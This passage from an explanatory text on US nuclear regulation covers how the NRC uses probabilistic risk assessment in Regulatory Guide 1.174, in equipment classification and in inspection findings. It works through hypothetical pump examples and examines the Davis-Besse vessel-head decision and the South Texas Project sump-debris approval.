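The safety goals are not licensing criteria, but the NRC still wanted its staff to use risk estimates in licensing. In August 1995 the Commission issued a policy statement on PRA with four parts:

- The staff should use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data support it, and in a way that complements deterministic rules and defense in depth.
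- They should use it to remove unnecessary conservatism and, where appropriate, to justify new requirements under the backfit rule. Companies must obey the existing rules until the NRC revises them.
- Estimates should be as realistic as practicable, and the public should be able to review the data.
- The staff should use the safety goals, with allowance for uncertainty, when they decide whether to propose new requirements for plants in general.

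The Commission hoped above all for better safety decisions. It also expected to use its own resources more efficiently and to place fewer unnecessary burdens on companies.

The staff turned this policy into a procedure in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in July 1998 as the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998). NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* lists the third revision, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), as the latest. The guide applies when the owner of a light-water reactor asks to change the plant's licensing basis, the rules, license conditions and commitments that govern the plant. An owner whose request follows positions the staff already accept doesn't normally need to supply risk information. As in the procedure that followed the Callaway case, the staff will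 ask for it anyway if they learn of an unforeseen hazard.

The staff chose to allow only small increases in risk, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. They wanted reactors to run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection". In theory, they could have let an owner drop any measure that adequate protection does not require, if the measure did little for safety or cost more than it was worth.

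### The five principles

A change should satisfy five principles, which have hardly altered since 1998:

1. It meets the current regulations, unless the owner explicitly asks for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

A hypothetical plant has a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Its normal supply of cooling water fails once in ten years on average. The plant has two backup pumps for this event, and either can cool the core alone. Each pump fails once in 100 demands, and both fail together once in 10,000, so the failure of both pumps contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵, to the CDF. The owner tests each pump every three months and wants to test every six. A longer interval gives a fault more time to develop unnoticed, and the owner's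 analyst estimates that both pumps would then fail in 1.3 of every 10,000 demands.

The test interval is in the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its license, so the owner needs a license amendment to change it. For the first principle, the staff check that no regulation requires the shorter interval. If one did, the owner would have to ask for an exemption.

For defense in depth, the owner looks at each of the plant's layers of protection and addresses seven considerations. Would the change

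- keep a reasonable balance among the layers,
- avoid relying too much on procedures in place of equipment,
- preserve duplicate, independent and varied systems,
- guard against a single cause that disables several components,
- keep several barriers between the fuel and the environment,
- guard against human error, and
- still meet the intent of the plant's design criteria?

The staff expanded this guidance in 2018 because the Commission wanted everyone to interpret defense in depth consistently. There is still no score for defense in depth, so an engineer has to judge whether a change significantly weakens one of the layers. A "reasonable balance" does not require the layers to be equally strong. The owner may use PRA results to support a claim that the balance is reasonable but cannot rely on them alone, because one purpose of the layers is to protect against failures that nobody has thought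 to model.

The two pumps keep separate power, controls and water supplies. Different crews test them in different weeks, so one crew's mistake is unlikely to disable both.

To check safety margins, the staff ask whether the plant still meets the codes and standards they have approved. The safety analysis must also meet its acceptance criteria, or the owner must propose new criteria that leave enough room for uncertainty. A pump tested twice a year must still deliver as much water as before, so the calculated fuel temperatures do not change.

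### The numerical regions

For the fourth principle, the staff compare the increase in CDF and LERF with three regions:

| Region | Increase in CDF, per reactor-year | Increase in LERF, per reactor-year | How the staff treat the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | They consider it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | They consider it only if the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and the total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
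| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | They would not normally consider it |

The limits on total CDF and LERF are the benchmarks used in place of the health objectives. A change that clearly reduces CDF and LERF satisfies the fourth principle whatever the totals are. If signs such as a bad operating history suggest that the totals are well above the benchmarks, the totals matter even for a very small increase, and the staff expect the owner to concentrate on reducing the risk.

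With the longer interval, the pumps' contribution to CDF rises from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The increase of 3 × 10⁻⁶ falls in Region II, so the owner must also show the total CDF. The total is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than half the benchmark.

Suppose that one in ten of the plant's core damage accidents, including the added ones, leads to a large early release. The LERF is then 4 × 10⁻⁶ before the change, which adds 3 × 10⁻⁷. This increase is also in Region II, and the new total of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ is below the benchmark of 10⁻⁵. The request therefore meets the numerical criteria for both core damage and large early release.

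The same request would fail at a plant that started with a CDF of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, because the total would reach 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. It would also fail if every added accident bypassed the containment. The increase in CDF would still be 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the increase in LERF would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ too, which is three times the upper boundary. (During some shutdown work the containment is open and the LERF test is of little use, so an owner may instead use a stricter benchmark for total CDF, such as 10⁻⁵.)

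Twenty requests that each added 3 × 10⁻⁶ would bring this plant from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to the benchmark, so the staff ask owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes. The staff also accept bundles of related changes, in which an improvement offsets an increase, but the owner may not trade more risk from fairly likely events for less risk from rare ones such as earthquakes. This restriction makes sense because PRAs treat hazards unevenly, and an owner could otherwise offset a well-measured increase with an improvement that exists mainly in the earthquake model.

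### Monitoring, and the decision as a whole

Under the fifth principle, the owner has to check whether the pumps perform as the analyst assumed. Counting failed tests would not be enough. With two pumps and two tests of each a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100 produces one failed test every 25 years on average. If the rate doubled to 2 in 100, and the pumps failed independently, the chance of losing both would quadruple and the change would add 3 × 10⁻⁵ to the CDF, which is well into Region I. But the owner would see only one failed test every 12 or 13 years on average.

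The owner therefore needs to watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as rising vibration or falling flow, and use experience with similar pumps elsewhere. The staff want poor performance detected long before it threatens public health. If the evidence is limited, they expect a slower, phased introduction, in which the owner might lengthen the interval for one pump and wait before doing the same for others.

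The staff consider all five principles together, and no single analysis is enough. The owner is supposed to show that the change meets every principle, so a good result on one does not excuse a failure on another. The amount of proof can vary. The staff accept a simpler risk analysis if the risk increase is tiny or the engineering case is strong, and they examine the PRA more closely if the case depends heavily on it.

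### The same numbers with weaker defenses

Suppose instead that the owner leaves the test interval alone and wants to move the controls of both pumps into one cabinet. The analyst estimates that a fire or electrical fault in the cabinet would disable both pumps in 3 of every 100,000 demands. This raises the chance of losing both from 1 to 1.3 in 10,000, as the longer test interval did. The increases in CDF and LERF are also the same, so the change meets the numerical guidelines.

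The change fails the defense-in-depth test because it gives the two pumps a common cause of failure, with nothing to guard against it. Previously, no single control fault could disable both. The staff expect a qualitative judgment on defense in depth even if the PRA includes the fault, and they would have good grounds to refuse the change.

The refusal is reasonable because the estimate for the cabinet rests on weaker evidence than the estimate for the pumps. Plants have tested pumps thousands of times, so the analyst has a fair idea of how often they fail. The cabinet figure depends on a rare fault that perhaps nobody has seen in this arrangement. If that fault actually disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, the change adds 10⁻⁴ to the CDF, ten times the upper boundary, and the total rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

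The owner could try to save the proposal by adding another defense, such as a separate control panel elsewhere in the plant. Relying on operators to run to the pumps and start them by hand would be less convincing, because it replaces equipment with a procedure and creates a new chance of human error.

### Near a boundary

The NRC calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry". On the guide's two charts, the shading darkens gradually, and a request gets more technical and management review as its results approach a line. A PRA is an approximation, and the staff do not think its result can settle which region a request belongs in. A sharp line would put increases of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ in different regions, although their uncertainty ranges would overlap almost completely. It would also encourage the model adjustments that Meserve feared.

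An owner whose results are close to a line, or slightly over it, has more to explain. The staff want to know which accidents account for most of the risk, how realistically the analyst modeled them, how much risk earlier changes have added, and how the new change would affect the operators' workload. They also ask what the benefits are and whether the owner could get them with a smaller increase in risk. The owner may argue that a change calculated to be in Region I belongs in Region II, for instance because the analyst's assumptions were pessimistic. Owners cannot make this argument to themselves in programs that let them approve certain changes on their own. An owner who exceeds the guidelines in those programs must treat them as unmet and may ask the NRC for approval. This exception is sensible because an owner should not exercise the regulator's discretion in its own favor.

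The staff treat the three kinds of uncertainty differently. For uncertain inputs, such as failure rates, they compare mean values with the guidelines. The mean is easy to miscalculate when two components share an uncertain failure rate. Suppose two identical pumps have the same failure rate, which is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. The mean chance that both fail is the average of 0.002² and 0.018², which is 1.64 × 10⁻⁴. Squaring the mean rate of 0.01 gives only 1 × 10⁻⁴, because it ignores the fact that if the rate is high for one pump, it is high for the other. With a demand for the pumps every ten years, this mistake would understate CDF by 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice the increase that the owner is asking for.

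When a model is uncertain, the owner tries reasonable alternatives, which are models that specialists broadly accept and that have at least as good a technical basis. If another model of how the pumps fail together tripled the increase to 9 × 10⁻⁶, the request would stay just inside Region II. If it quadrupled the increase to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the owner would have to show why that model does not apply to this plant or propose a compensating measure.

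For accidents missing from the PRA, the owner can estimate a worst case, extend the analysis, or argue that including those accidents would not change the result. The owner can also design the change so that it does not affect them. For example, an owner whose PRA does not cover shutdown could keep the three-month test interval during shutdowns. This approach is enough for increases in Region III, where the owner does not need to calculate the total, but in Region II the missing accidents still count toward the total.

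Blurry boundaries suit imprecise estimates, but they make decisions harder to predict and check, because two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same request. The staff acknowledge that the comparison is "somewhat subjective" and ask for a well-documented basis. An outsider can examine that basis but has no simple test of whether the decision was right.

### When is a PRA good enough?

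The staff rely mainly on Regulatory Guide 1.200 to decide whether the owner's PRA is acceptable, rather than building their own for each request. The model must cover the relevant hazards and operating modes in enough detail to show the effect of the change, use sound methods, and represent the plant as it actually is, including earlier changes. The 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174 replaced the term "PRA quality" with "PRA acceptability", which better reflects that a model may be good enough for one decision but not for another.

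The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society wrote the standard that Regulatory Guide 1.200 endorses. It has grades called capability categories, and a higher grade means a more detailed, realistic and plant-specific model. The NRC staff expect the second category, which matches current good practice, to be enough for most purposes. Independent specialists compare the PRA with the standard in a peer review. The owner reports the results to the NRC and either fixes each open finding or explains why it does not matter for the request.

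Peer review is good at finding departures from accepted practice but less likely to find mistakes in the practice itself, because the reviewers come from the same profession as the analysts. The NRC's own review, which concentrates on the parts of the model that affect the decision, is a partial safeguard. The standard also had gaps in 2018. It covered CDF and LERF during operation at power, but the societies were still developing standards for shutdown and for full Level 2 analysis.

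For reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, the guidance is still provisional. The NRC published a trial guide for them, Regulatory Guide 1.247, in March 2022, and the trial ended in May 2024. In August 2026 it issued a slightly revised version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), with a three-year trial to follow the public comment period. The guide does not contain final staff positions, because the staff think real applications are the best way to resolve the remaining technical issues. Relying on real applications is hard to avoid with so few such reactors, but it means the first applicants will help test the method the NRC uses to judge them.

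The day after that notice, the NRC published another, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), requesting comments on draft guidance for staff who review PRAs and other systematic risk evaluations. The NRC is therefore preparing for applicants who do not submit a conventional PRA.

### Sorting equipment by risk

Risk estimates continue to affect a plant after it has a license. Traditionally, the NRC divided equipment into safety-related, which the plant needs to survive its design-basis accidents, and everything else. Safety-related equipment gets special treatment, including strict quality assurance and testing. Under a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69, an owner may also sort equipment by its importance to risk:

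| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | Keeps its special treatment | Gets relief from much of it, but the owner must have reasonable confidence that it will work |
| **Not safety-related** | Gets extra attention, to match its role in the PRA | Gets ordinary industrial treatment |

One way to measure a component's importance is to assume that it has failed and recalculate the CDF. If one of the invented plant's pumps is out of service, core damage follows whenever the normal supply fails (0.1 times per year) and the other pump does not start (probability 0.01), so its frequency is 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻³, per year. The rest of the plant adds 3 × 10⁻⁵, bringing the CDF to about 26 times its usual value, so the pump is plainly important. A valve whose failure barely changes the CDF may belong in the low category, but NRC guidance generally treats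 equipment as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence otherwise.

The calculation tests one component at a time, but an owner may relax the treatment of hundreds. If cheaper parts or less frequent maintenance made many of them fail more often, or fail together, the combined effect could be large even though each one scored low. The staff call this their principal concern about changes that affect a large class of equipment, and it is the main reason they want monitoring to continue after approval.

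### Coloring inspection findings

The NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to inspect reactors and respond to problems since April 2000. When inspectors find a failure by the owner that affects accident risk, the staff estimate how much it added to the CDF. A finding is green if the increase is below 10⁻⁶, white from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ and red above that. The boundaries for LERF are again ten times lower. Worse colors bring more inspections and attention from senior officials. The staff use other criteria for findings in areas such as security and emergency planning.

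Suppose a bad repair leaves one of the pumps unable to start for 11 days, or 3% of a year. The CDF is about 10⁻³ higher than usual during those days, so the mistake adds about 3 × 10⁻⁵ averaged over the year, and the finding is yellow. It would be yellow even if the owner had fixed the pump before the inspector heard of it, because the color depends on the risk that the mistake created.

On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted to reduce this program. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the revisions the most substantial since the program began and reports cuts of about 38% in safety inspection resources and 50% in security inspection resources. Each site keeps its two resident inspectors, but the NRC will send fewer and smaller teams from its regional offices and do some inspections remotely.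 The staff will document fewer findings of very low significance, although owners must still correct every violation.

### Effects on safety and cost

The NRC justifies the cuts by the industry's record. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* claims clear, long-term evidence that the fleet's performance has improved since 2000. It adds that some inspections used a lot of staff time and produced few findings or safety benefits.

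Even if performance has improved, it is hard to tell whether the oversight program caused the improvement. Every plant entered the program at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and owners were also gaining experience and replacing equipment. The recent record of accident precursors does not settle the question, because it shows no significant trend in the overall rate. A lack of inspection findings is also ambiguous, since an owner may keep an area in good order because inspectors look at it.

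The evidence on cost is mostly about effort. Fewer inspection hours should save money for both the NRC and the owners, and the 38% cut in hours directly measures the NRC's part of that saving. It is weak evidence of what risk-informed licensing costs, because an owner has to build a PRA, keep it current and pay for peer reviews. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, acknowledged a related problem in July 2026, when the agency proposed further risk-informed alternatives to its prescriptive rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that he worried such programs might exist on paper but be so hard to use that later applicants would avoid them.

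The 2026 changes will also make the oversight program harder to evaluate. If the staff document fewer green findings, the count will fall even if plants are no safer. To tell whether the shorter inspections miss anything important, the NRC will need measures that do not depend on the number of documented findings, such as equipment failures in service and accident precursors.

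## What happened when the method met real plants?

In the autumn of 2001, the NRC staff used the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174 to decide whether Davis-Besse, a reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, had to shut down for an inspection. They had no guidance for shutdown decisions, so they used this guide, which was for license changes. They justified this by calling the plant a "special circumstance" in which compliance might not be enough. The fullest account is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It includes a technical appendix by three university engineers.

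### Suspected cracks at Davis-Besse

The head of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel was a steel cap 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it and held the control rods. If a crack runs around a nozzle, the nozzle can snap and the pressure inside the vessel can eject it, letting cooling water escape through the hole. In the spring of 2001, inspectors found large cracks of this kind at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown that would begin on March 31, 2002.

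There were strong grounds for suspecting cracks in the nozzles at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and FirstEnergy's own analyses implied that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles, so the plant was probably violating its license. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that basis, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant down. In its 28 years, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after control room staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania fell asleep on duty.

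The staff therefore drafted an order on the basis that a hazardous condition might exist. The table gives the staff's view of the five principles that September and the NRC's view in February 2003, after it had learned the condition of the head.

| Principle | Staff's view, September 2001 | NRC review, February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the regulations | Yes. Later that autumn the staff thought probably not | No. Coolant had leaked for an extended period |
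| Defense in depth | No. The required inspections could miss cracked nozzles, because inspectors did not have to remove the insulation above them | No. Poor maintenance had weakened it |
| Safety margins | No, for the same reason | No. A thin lining that was not designed to hold the pressure was holding it |
| Small increase in risk | No. The estimate was close to an unacceptable level and very uncertain | No. The risk exceeded the numerical guideline |
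| Monitoring | No, for the same reason as defense in depth | No. There was no basis for expecting the owner to monitor the damage properly |

On November 21 the staff told the commissioners that they intended to issue the order. A week later the staff asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. According to Travers, in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, the company offered to shut down by February 16, inspect every nozzle, run the reactor 7°F cooler to slow the cracking, do less maintenance on backup systems while the plant was running, and provide extra training and dedicated personnel. The staff accepted these terms on December 4.

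One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature would hardly affect cracks over seven weeks. The one measure the staff thought mattered was assigning an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle came out. After the decision, they learned that this operator would also have other duties.

The staff had met on November 28 to decide. Brian Sheron, the main decision-maker, asked whether they could accept operation until February 16, and three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. The second question shifted the burden of proof. A plant that complies with the rules has a presumption in its favor, but the staff had turned to the five principles because they thought compliance did not settle the matter.

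### The risk estimate

The NRC calculated its estimate by multiplying how often a nozzle would be ejected by the probability that the resulting loss of water would damage the core. For that probability, the staff used FirstEnergy's figure of 2.7 × 10⁻³.

FirstEnergy estimated the frequency of an ejection at 2.6 × 10⁻³ per year. Its analysts had excluded the four nozzles at the center of the head because they thought those nozzles could not develop the dangerous kind of crack. The 2002 inspection found cracks in three central nozzles, one of which had a crack of that kind. The NRC staff did not count the company's search for cracks at an earlier shutdown in its favor, and got 3.4 × 10⁻² per year, 13 times the company's figure. A staff member then reduced this to 2 × 10⁻². When asked in 2004 to explain the reduction, the NRC said only that the new figure was a best estimate, whereas the old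 one had used a pessimistic value for the fracture calculations.

Multiplying 2 × 10⁻² by 2.7 × 10⁻³ gives an increase in CDF of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This roughly doubled the plant's CDF and was more than five times the largest increase the staff would normally consider for a license change. With FirstEnergy's estimate of ejections, the increase was 7 × 10⁻⁶, which the staff could have considered. Under the numerical guideline alone, the outcome would have depended on whose estimate of cracking the NRC believed.

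The staff did no formal uncertainty analysis, and GAO's engineers thought such an analysis would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value. The NRC later told the engineers that its current estimates for nozzle cracking were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but did not explain why it believed this.

The NRC's main defense was that the risk would last only seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year. Over that time, the added probability of core damage was 7 × 10⁻⁶, which the staff rounded down to 5 × 10⁻⁶. In 2004, agency officials argued that the increase should be averaged over a whole year, counting the other 45 weeks as zero, to bring it within the range the staff could consider. The engineers called this reading "at best unusual".

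The NRC had a point, since seven weeks of extra risk is better than thirty years of it. But the agency's guidance on relaxing technical specifications limited the added probability itself to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimate was ten times higher. NRC officials replied that they had accepted much larger temporary risks at other plants.

Officials disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced the decision. One wanted the plant closed because the data were too poor to show that an ejection was unlikely. Others accepted the February date largely because of the estimate, and another said he had ignored it. Sheron called it a "calibration point" that would have mattered only if it had been wildly extreme. The NRC's own estimate supported closing Davis-Besse, as did the staff's judgment on defense in depth, margins and monitoring. Officials kept the plant open on a further judgment and did not record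 their reasons, whereas the usual fear is that officials will follow risk estimates too closely.

### What the inspection found

The plant shut down on February 16, 2002. Workers cleared the vessel head of about 900 pounds of boric acid, which is added to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. They found three cracked nozzles, which matched the staff's predictions. In March they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of the nozzles. Leaking acid had eaten through the whole thickness of the steel, down to a stainless-steel lining a fraction of an inch thick, which had bulged and begun to crack.

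The risk estimate did not include corrosion of the head. The staff believed that leaking water would flash into steam at about 600°F and leave harmless dry crystals. They had reason to doubt this, because the NRC had written to owners about boric acid corrosion in 1988. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute published tests showing that steel corroded much faster at 600°F than at lower temperatures, and in other tests the acid removed about four inches of steel a year. An NRC official later said the staff had not considered the institute's data because the institute had not formally submitted its report. The institute said it had not submitted the report because the NRC charges a fee.

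The NRC had considered corrosion of the head in a 1994 internal memorandum but set the issue aside, because some analyses showed that a leak would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. After the discovery, FirstEnergy concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. The analyses were therefore roughly right about the time available, but nobody checked whether a leak had already lasted that long.

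Inspectors had missed several signs. A resident inspector saw a photograph of rust streaks among the white crystals and did not recognize what they meant. Rust particles had also clogged filters inside the containment. In 2000, when the NRC adopted its risk-informed inspection program, it discontinued its procedure for inspecting corrosion control, which inspectors had rarely used because other work had priority. An agency that ranks its inspections by estimated risk will spend little time on a hazard it has wrongly ranked low, so it is less likely to discover the mistake.

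In 2004 the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for 2 to 13 months after February 16 before the head failed. FirstEnergy's original plan would have kept it running for six more weeks, most of the time available under the low estimate. But most of the corrosion had happened long before the dispute, so an inspection on December 31 would have found much the same cavity. Inspectors and the company had already overlooked the danger for years, and the shutdown decision prolonged it by seven weeks.

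### The risk in hindsight

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the risk for the year before the discovery. Specialists judged how large the cavity might have been and how fast it might have grown, and the analysts calculated how likely it was to burst. They estimated a 17% chance of a small leak that year, a 1.5% chance of a medium one and a 3% chance of a large one, for which the usual figure is 5 in a million.

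The analysis also covered two faults that engineers found while the plant was shut. Loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump, a pit in the containment floor from which the emergency pumps draw water once their storage tank is empty. Debris in the water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Together, the three faults added 6 × 10⁻³ to the probability of core damage that year. Nearly 5 × 10⁻³ of that comes from a sequence in which a large leak occurs (probability 0.03), the sump is blocked (0.2), and the pumps cannot keep drawing enough water from it (0.8).

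This figure is not directly comparable with the 5 × 10⁻⁶ for seven weeks, because it covers a longer time and includes faults unrelated to the nozzles. It is fairer to compare the risk from the head alone. With a normal sump and normal pumps, the damaged head added more than 10⁻⁴ to the probability of core damage in that year. The 2001 estimate, which covered only nozzle ejection, was 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

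For nozzle ejection, the hazard they were examining, the staff had used a frequency about twice the 2005 analysts' figure of roughly 10⁻² a year. The staff's estimate of the overall risk was too low because it omitted the cavity and, to a lesser extent, because it assumed that the sump would almost certainly work. For a medium break in the head, the 2005 analysts gave the sump a 3% chance of failing and the pumps an even chance of coping if it did. These figures alone imply a 1.5% chance of core damage after such a break, over five times the 2.7 × 10⁻³ used in 2001.

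The faults were much more dangerous together than any one was alone. The sump fault became a major danger only because the head might burst. With normal break frequencies, it would have added only a few chances in a million to the probability of core damage, or a few in 100,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

### How the reviewers judged the decision

GAO concluded that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility. It could not say whether the decision was reasonable, because the staff had kept no record of the crucial meeting or of how FirstEnergy's measures changed their view of the five principles. The staff sent the company their reasons a year late, with a four-page evaluation. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC refused, saying that its existing guidance was enough and that senior managers should decide the unusual cases. In a letter on GAO's draft, the NRC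 (2004) complained that the draft did not give a balanced perspective and said, among other things, that a regulator has to rely on owners for accurate information.

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, made a more serious charge in December 2002. According to the trade magazine ENR, he found that the staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for a unanimous Commission that one of the five findings was partly correct and that the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the NRC's files to support or refute the charge about FirstEnergy's costs.

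That dispute is partly legal. The NRC could consider FirstEnergy's costs only if adequate protection did not require the shutdown, and in that case the staff should have compared those costs with the benefit of shutting down. GAO's engineers found no cost-benefit analysis, and without a record nobody outside the agency can tell which kind of decision the staff thought they were making.

### Debris in the sump

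The sump problem extended beyond Davis-Besse. When a pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, the jet of hot water strips insulation and paint from nearby equipment. The water carries the debris to the sump, where strainers keep it out of the emergency pumps. Fibers can form a mat on the strainers and trap finer particles until too little water gets through. The pumps that cool the core and those that spray the containment draw from the same sump, so one blockage can disable both.

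The NRC made this Generic Safety Issue 191 in 1996. Nuclear Plant Journal's *Risk-Informed Resolution of GSI-191* (2018) says it had been an industrywide issue for 20 years. Older PRAs had put the sump's probability of failure at 5 in 100,000. Using research done for the generic issue, the NRC's Davis-Besse analysts put it at 0.6 after a large pipe break, before accounting for the plant's unsuitable paint and debris. The older estimate was too low by a factor of about 12,000, and every backup pump depended on the sump.

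At the South Texas Project, which has two reactors southwest of Houston, the owner responded to a 2004 NRC request by installing much larger strainers, with an area of 1,880 square feet. It still could not show by testing that they would work after every possible pipe break, as a deterministic solution required. The remaining remedy was to replace the fibrous insulation, which the company estimated would cost about $43 million and expose its workers to a total of 176 rem. Billings, Kaspar and Kee argue in *Generic Safety Issue 191* that the safety benefit did not justify the exposure. Two of the three worked for the plant's operator.

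### The South Texas method

The operator applied for a risk-informed solution in June 2013, with its plant as the industry's pilot. Two years later, after revising its method, it sent the NRC *Supplement 2 to STP Pilot Submittal and Requests for Exemptions* (STPNOC, 2015). In the revised method, called RoverD ("risk over deterministic"), analysts compare the debris from each possible break with the amount that the strainers handled in tests. They treat a break as solved if the tests cover it. Otherwise, they assume that the strainers fail and the core is damaged, and they add the break's whole frequency to the CDF.

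Here is the calculation for an invented plant whose strainers passed a test with 200 pounds of fiber.

| Break | Fiber reaching the strainers | Frequency per reactor-year | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 pounds | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Covered by the test |
| Medium | 90 pounds | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Covered by the test |
| Large, in most places | 160 pounds | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Covered by the test |
| Large, beside the thickest insulation | 300 pounds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Counted as core damage |

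CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁷ higher than at a plant whose strainers never clog. If the containment fails early in one of every 50 such accidents, LERF is 4 × 10⁻⁹ higher. Both increases are in the lowest of the guide's three regions.

The real results were in the same region, with an increase below 10⁻⁶ for CDF and below 10⁻⁷ for LERF. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reports that the plant also kept adequate defense in depth and safety margins, and that RoverD made the review simpler. The review was simpler because the company claimed no benefit from a model of how a mat of fiber behaves beyond the tested range, so the NRC did not have to accept one.

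The NRC approved the request on July 11, 2017, by amending the plant's licenses (NRC, *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2*, 2017). The regulations require a plant to show by deterministic analysis that it can cope with these breaks, so the company also needed exemptions. According to the Federal Register (2017), the exemptions allowed it to use a risk-informed analysis of debris instead. They covered the requirements for emergency core cooling, removing heat from the containment and cleaning its atmosphere.

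### Two ways of handling what nobody knew

In both cases the staff had a number and a large gap in their knowledge. The South Texas analysts did not know whether the strainers would survive more debris than the tests had used, so they assumed the worst, that the strainers would always fail. The Davis-Besse analysts did not know what the leaking acid was doing to the steel, and their calculation treated the damage as zero. The South Texas analysts could do better partly because they already knew what they were uncertain about, and analysts can assign a worst case only to a hazard they have thought of.

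The NRC staff reviewing Davis-Besse could have allowed for this by giving more weight to the principles that do not depend on the model. They had already found defense in depth, margins and monitoring inadequate. An inspection would also have shown them the condition of the nozzles. FirstEnergy would have had to do one within months anyway, so shutting down in December would only have made it happen sooner. At South Texas, delay would not have settled the question, and removing the insulation would certainly have exposed workers to radiation to prevent a very unlikely accident.

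The South Texas request also openly asked for exemptions, so the NRC had to say which requirements it was waiving. The review took four years and the amendment document runs to 194 pages, though its length doesn't prove its quality. The Davis-Besse staff did not have four years, but they could have taken a few hours to record why they had changed their minds.

### Objections to the South Texas approval

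The method is pessimistic about breaks that produce more debris than was tested, but optimistic about the rest, because it assumes the strainers never clog after them. In the invented plant, a 1% chance of clogging after a small break would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the CDF, 25 times the calculated increase. This failure is implausible because the small break produces only a tenth of the tested debris. The test provides less assurance for the large break that produces 160 pounds of debris, but that break is so rare that a 1% chance of clogging would add only 5 × 10⁻⁸. The approval is therefore sound only if the tests used a realistic mixture of debris and left a wide margin for the more common breaks.

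A break that produces too much debris also weakens defense in depth, because the same blockage stops both the core cooling and the containment sprays. The containment may then fail days later unless the plant has another way to cool it, such as fan coolers. LERF excludes a release that late, so the low figure doesn't show that the surrounding land is protected.

The company's comparison of doses is plausible, but it depends on how small the risk is. If new insulation lowered the CDF of each reactor by 10⁻⁶, the most that the lowest region allows, for 30 years, it would prevent 6 × 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents on average. To offset the dose from the work, each prevented accident would have to avert about 3 million person-rem on average. A very bad release could cause that much, but an accident held within the containment would cause far less. If the real reduction in CDF is a fifth as large,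 the break-even dose is 15 million person-rem per accident, and the case for leaving the existing insulation in place is strong.

The most serious objection concerns the frequency of large breaks. No commercial water-cooled reactor has had a break in its largest cooling pipes, so analysts estimate the frequency from smaller failures and expert judgment. That estimate is also for pipes in ordinary condition. At Davis-Besse, undetected corrosion of the reactor vessel head raised the estimated chance of a large break from 5 in a million to 3 in 100, a factor of 6,000. The corrosion came from a leak of about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the unidentified leakage that the plant's license allowed. Such damage may be much less likely in pipes. But the strainers at South Texas have not passed a test for the worst breaks, so the plant depends more heavily on inspectors finding damaged pipes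 before they break.

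## How does the NRC put a price on risk reduction?

The owner at South Texas argued that new insulation would cost too much for the safety it would add. The NRC makes a similar comparison when it wants to require an improvement, but it may consider costs only for improvements that go beyond adequate protection.

### Where cost may count

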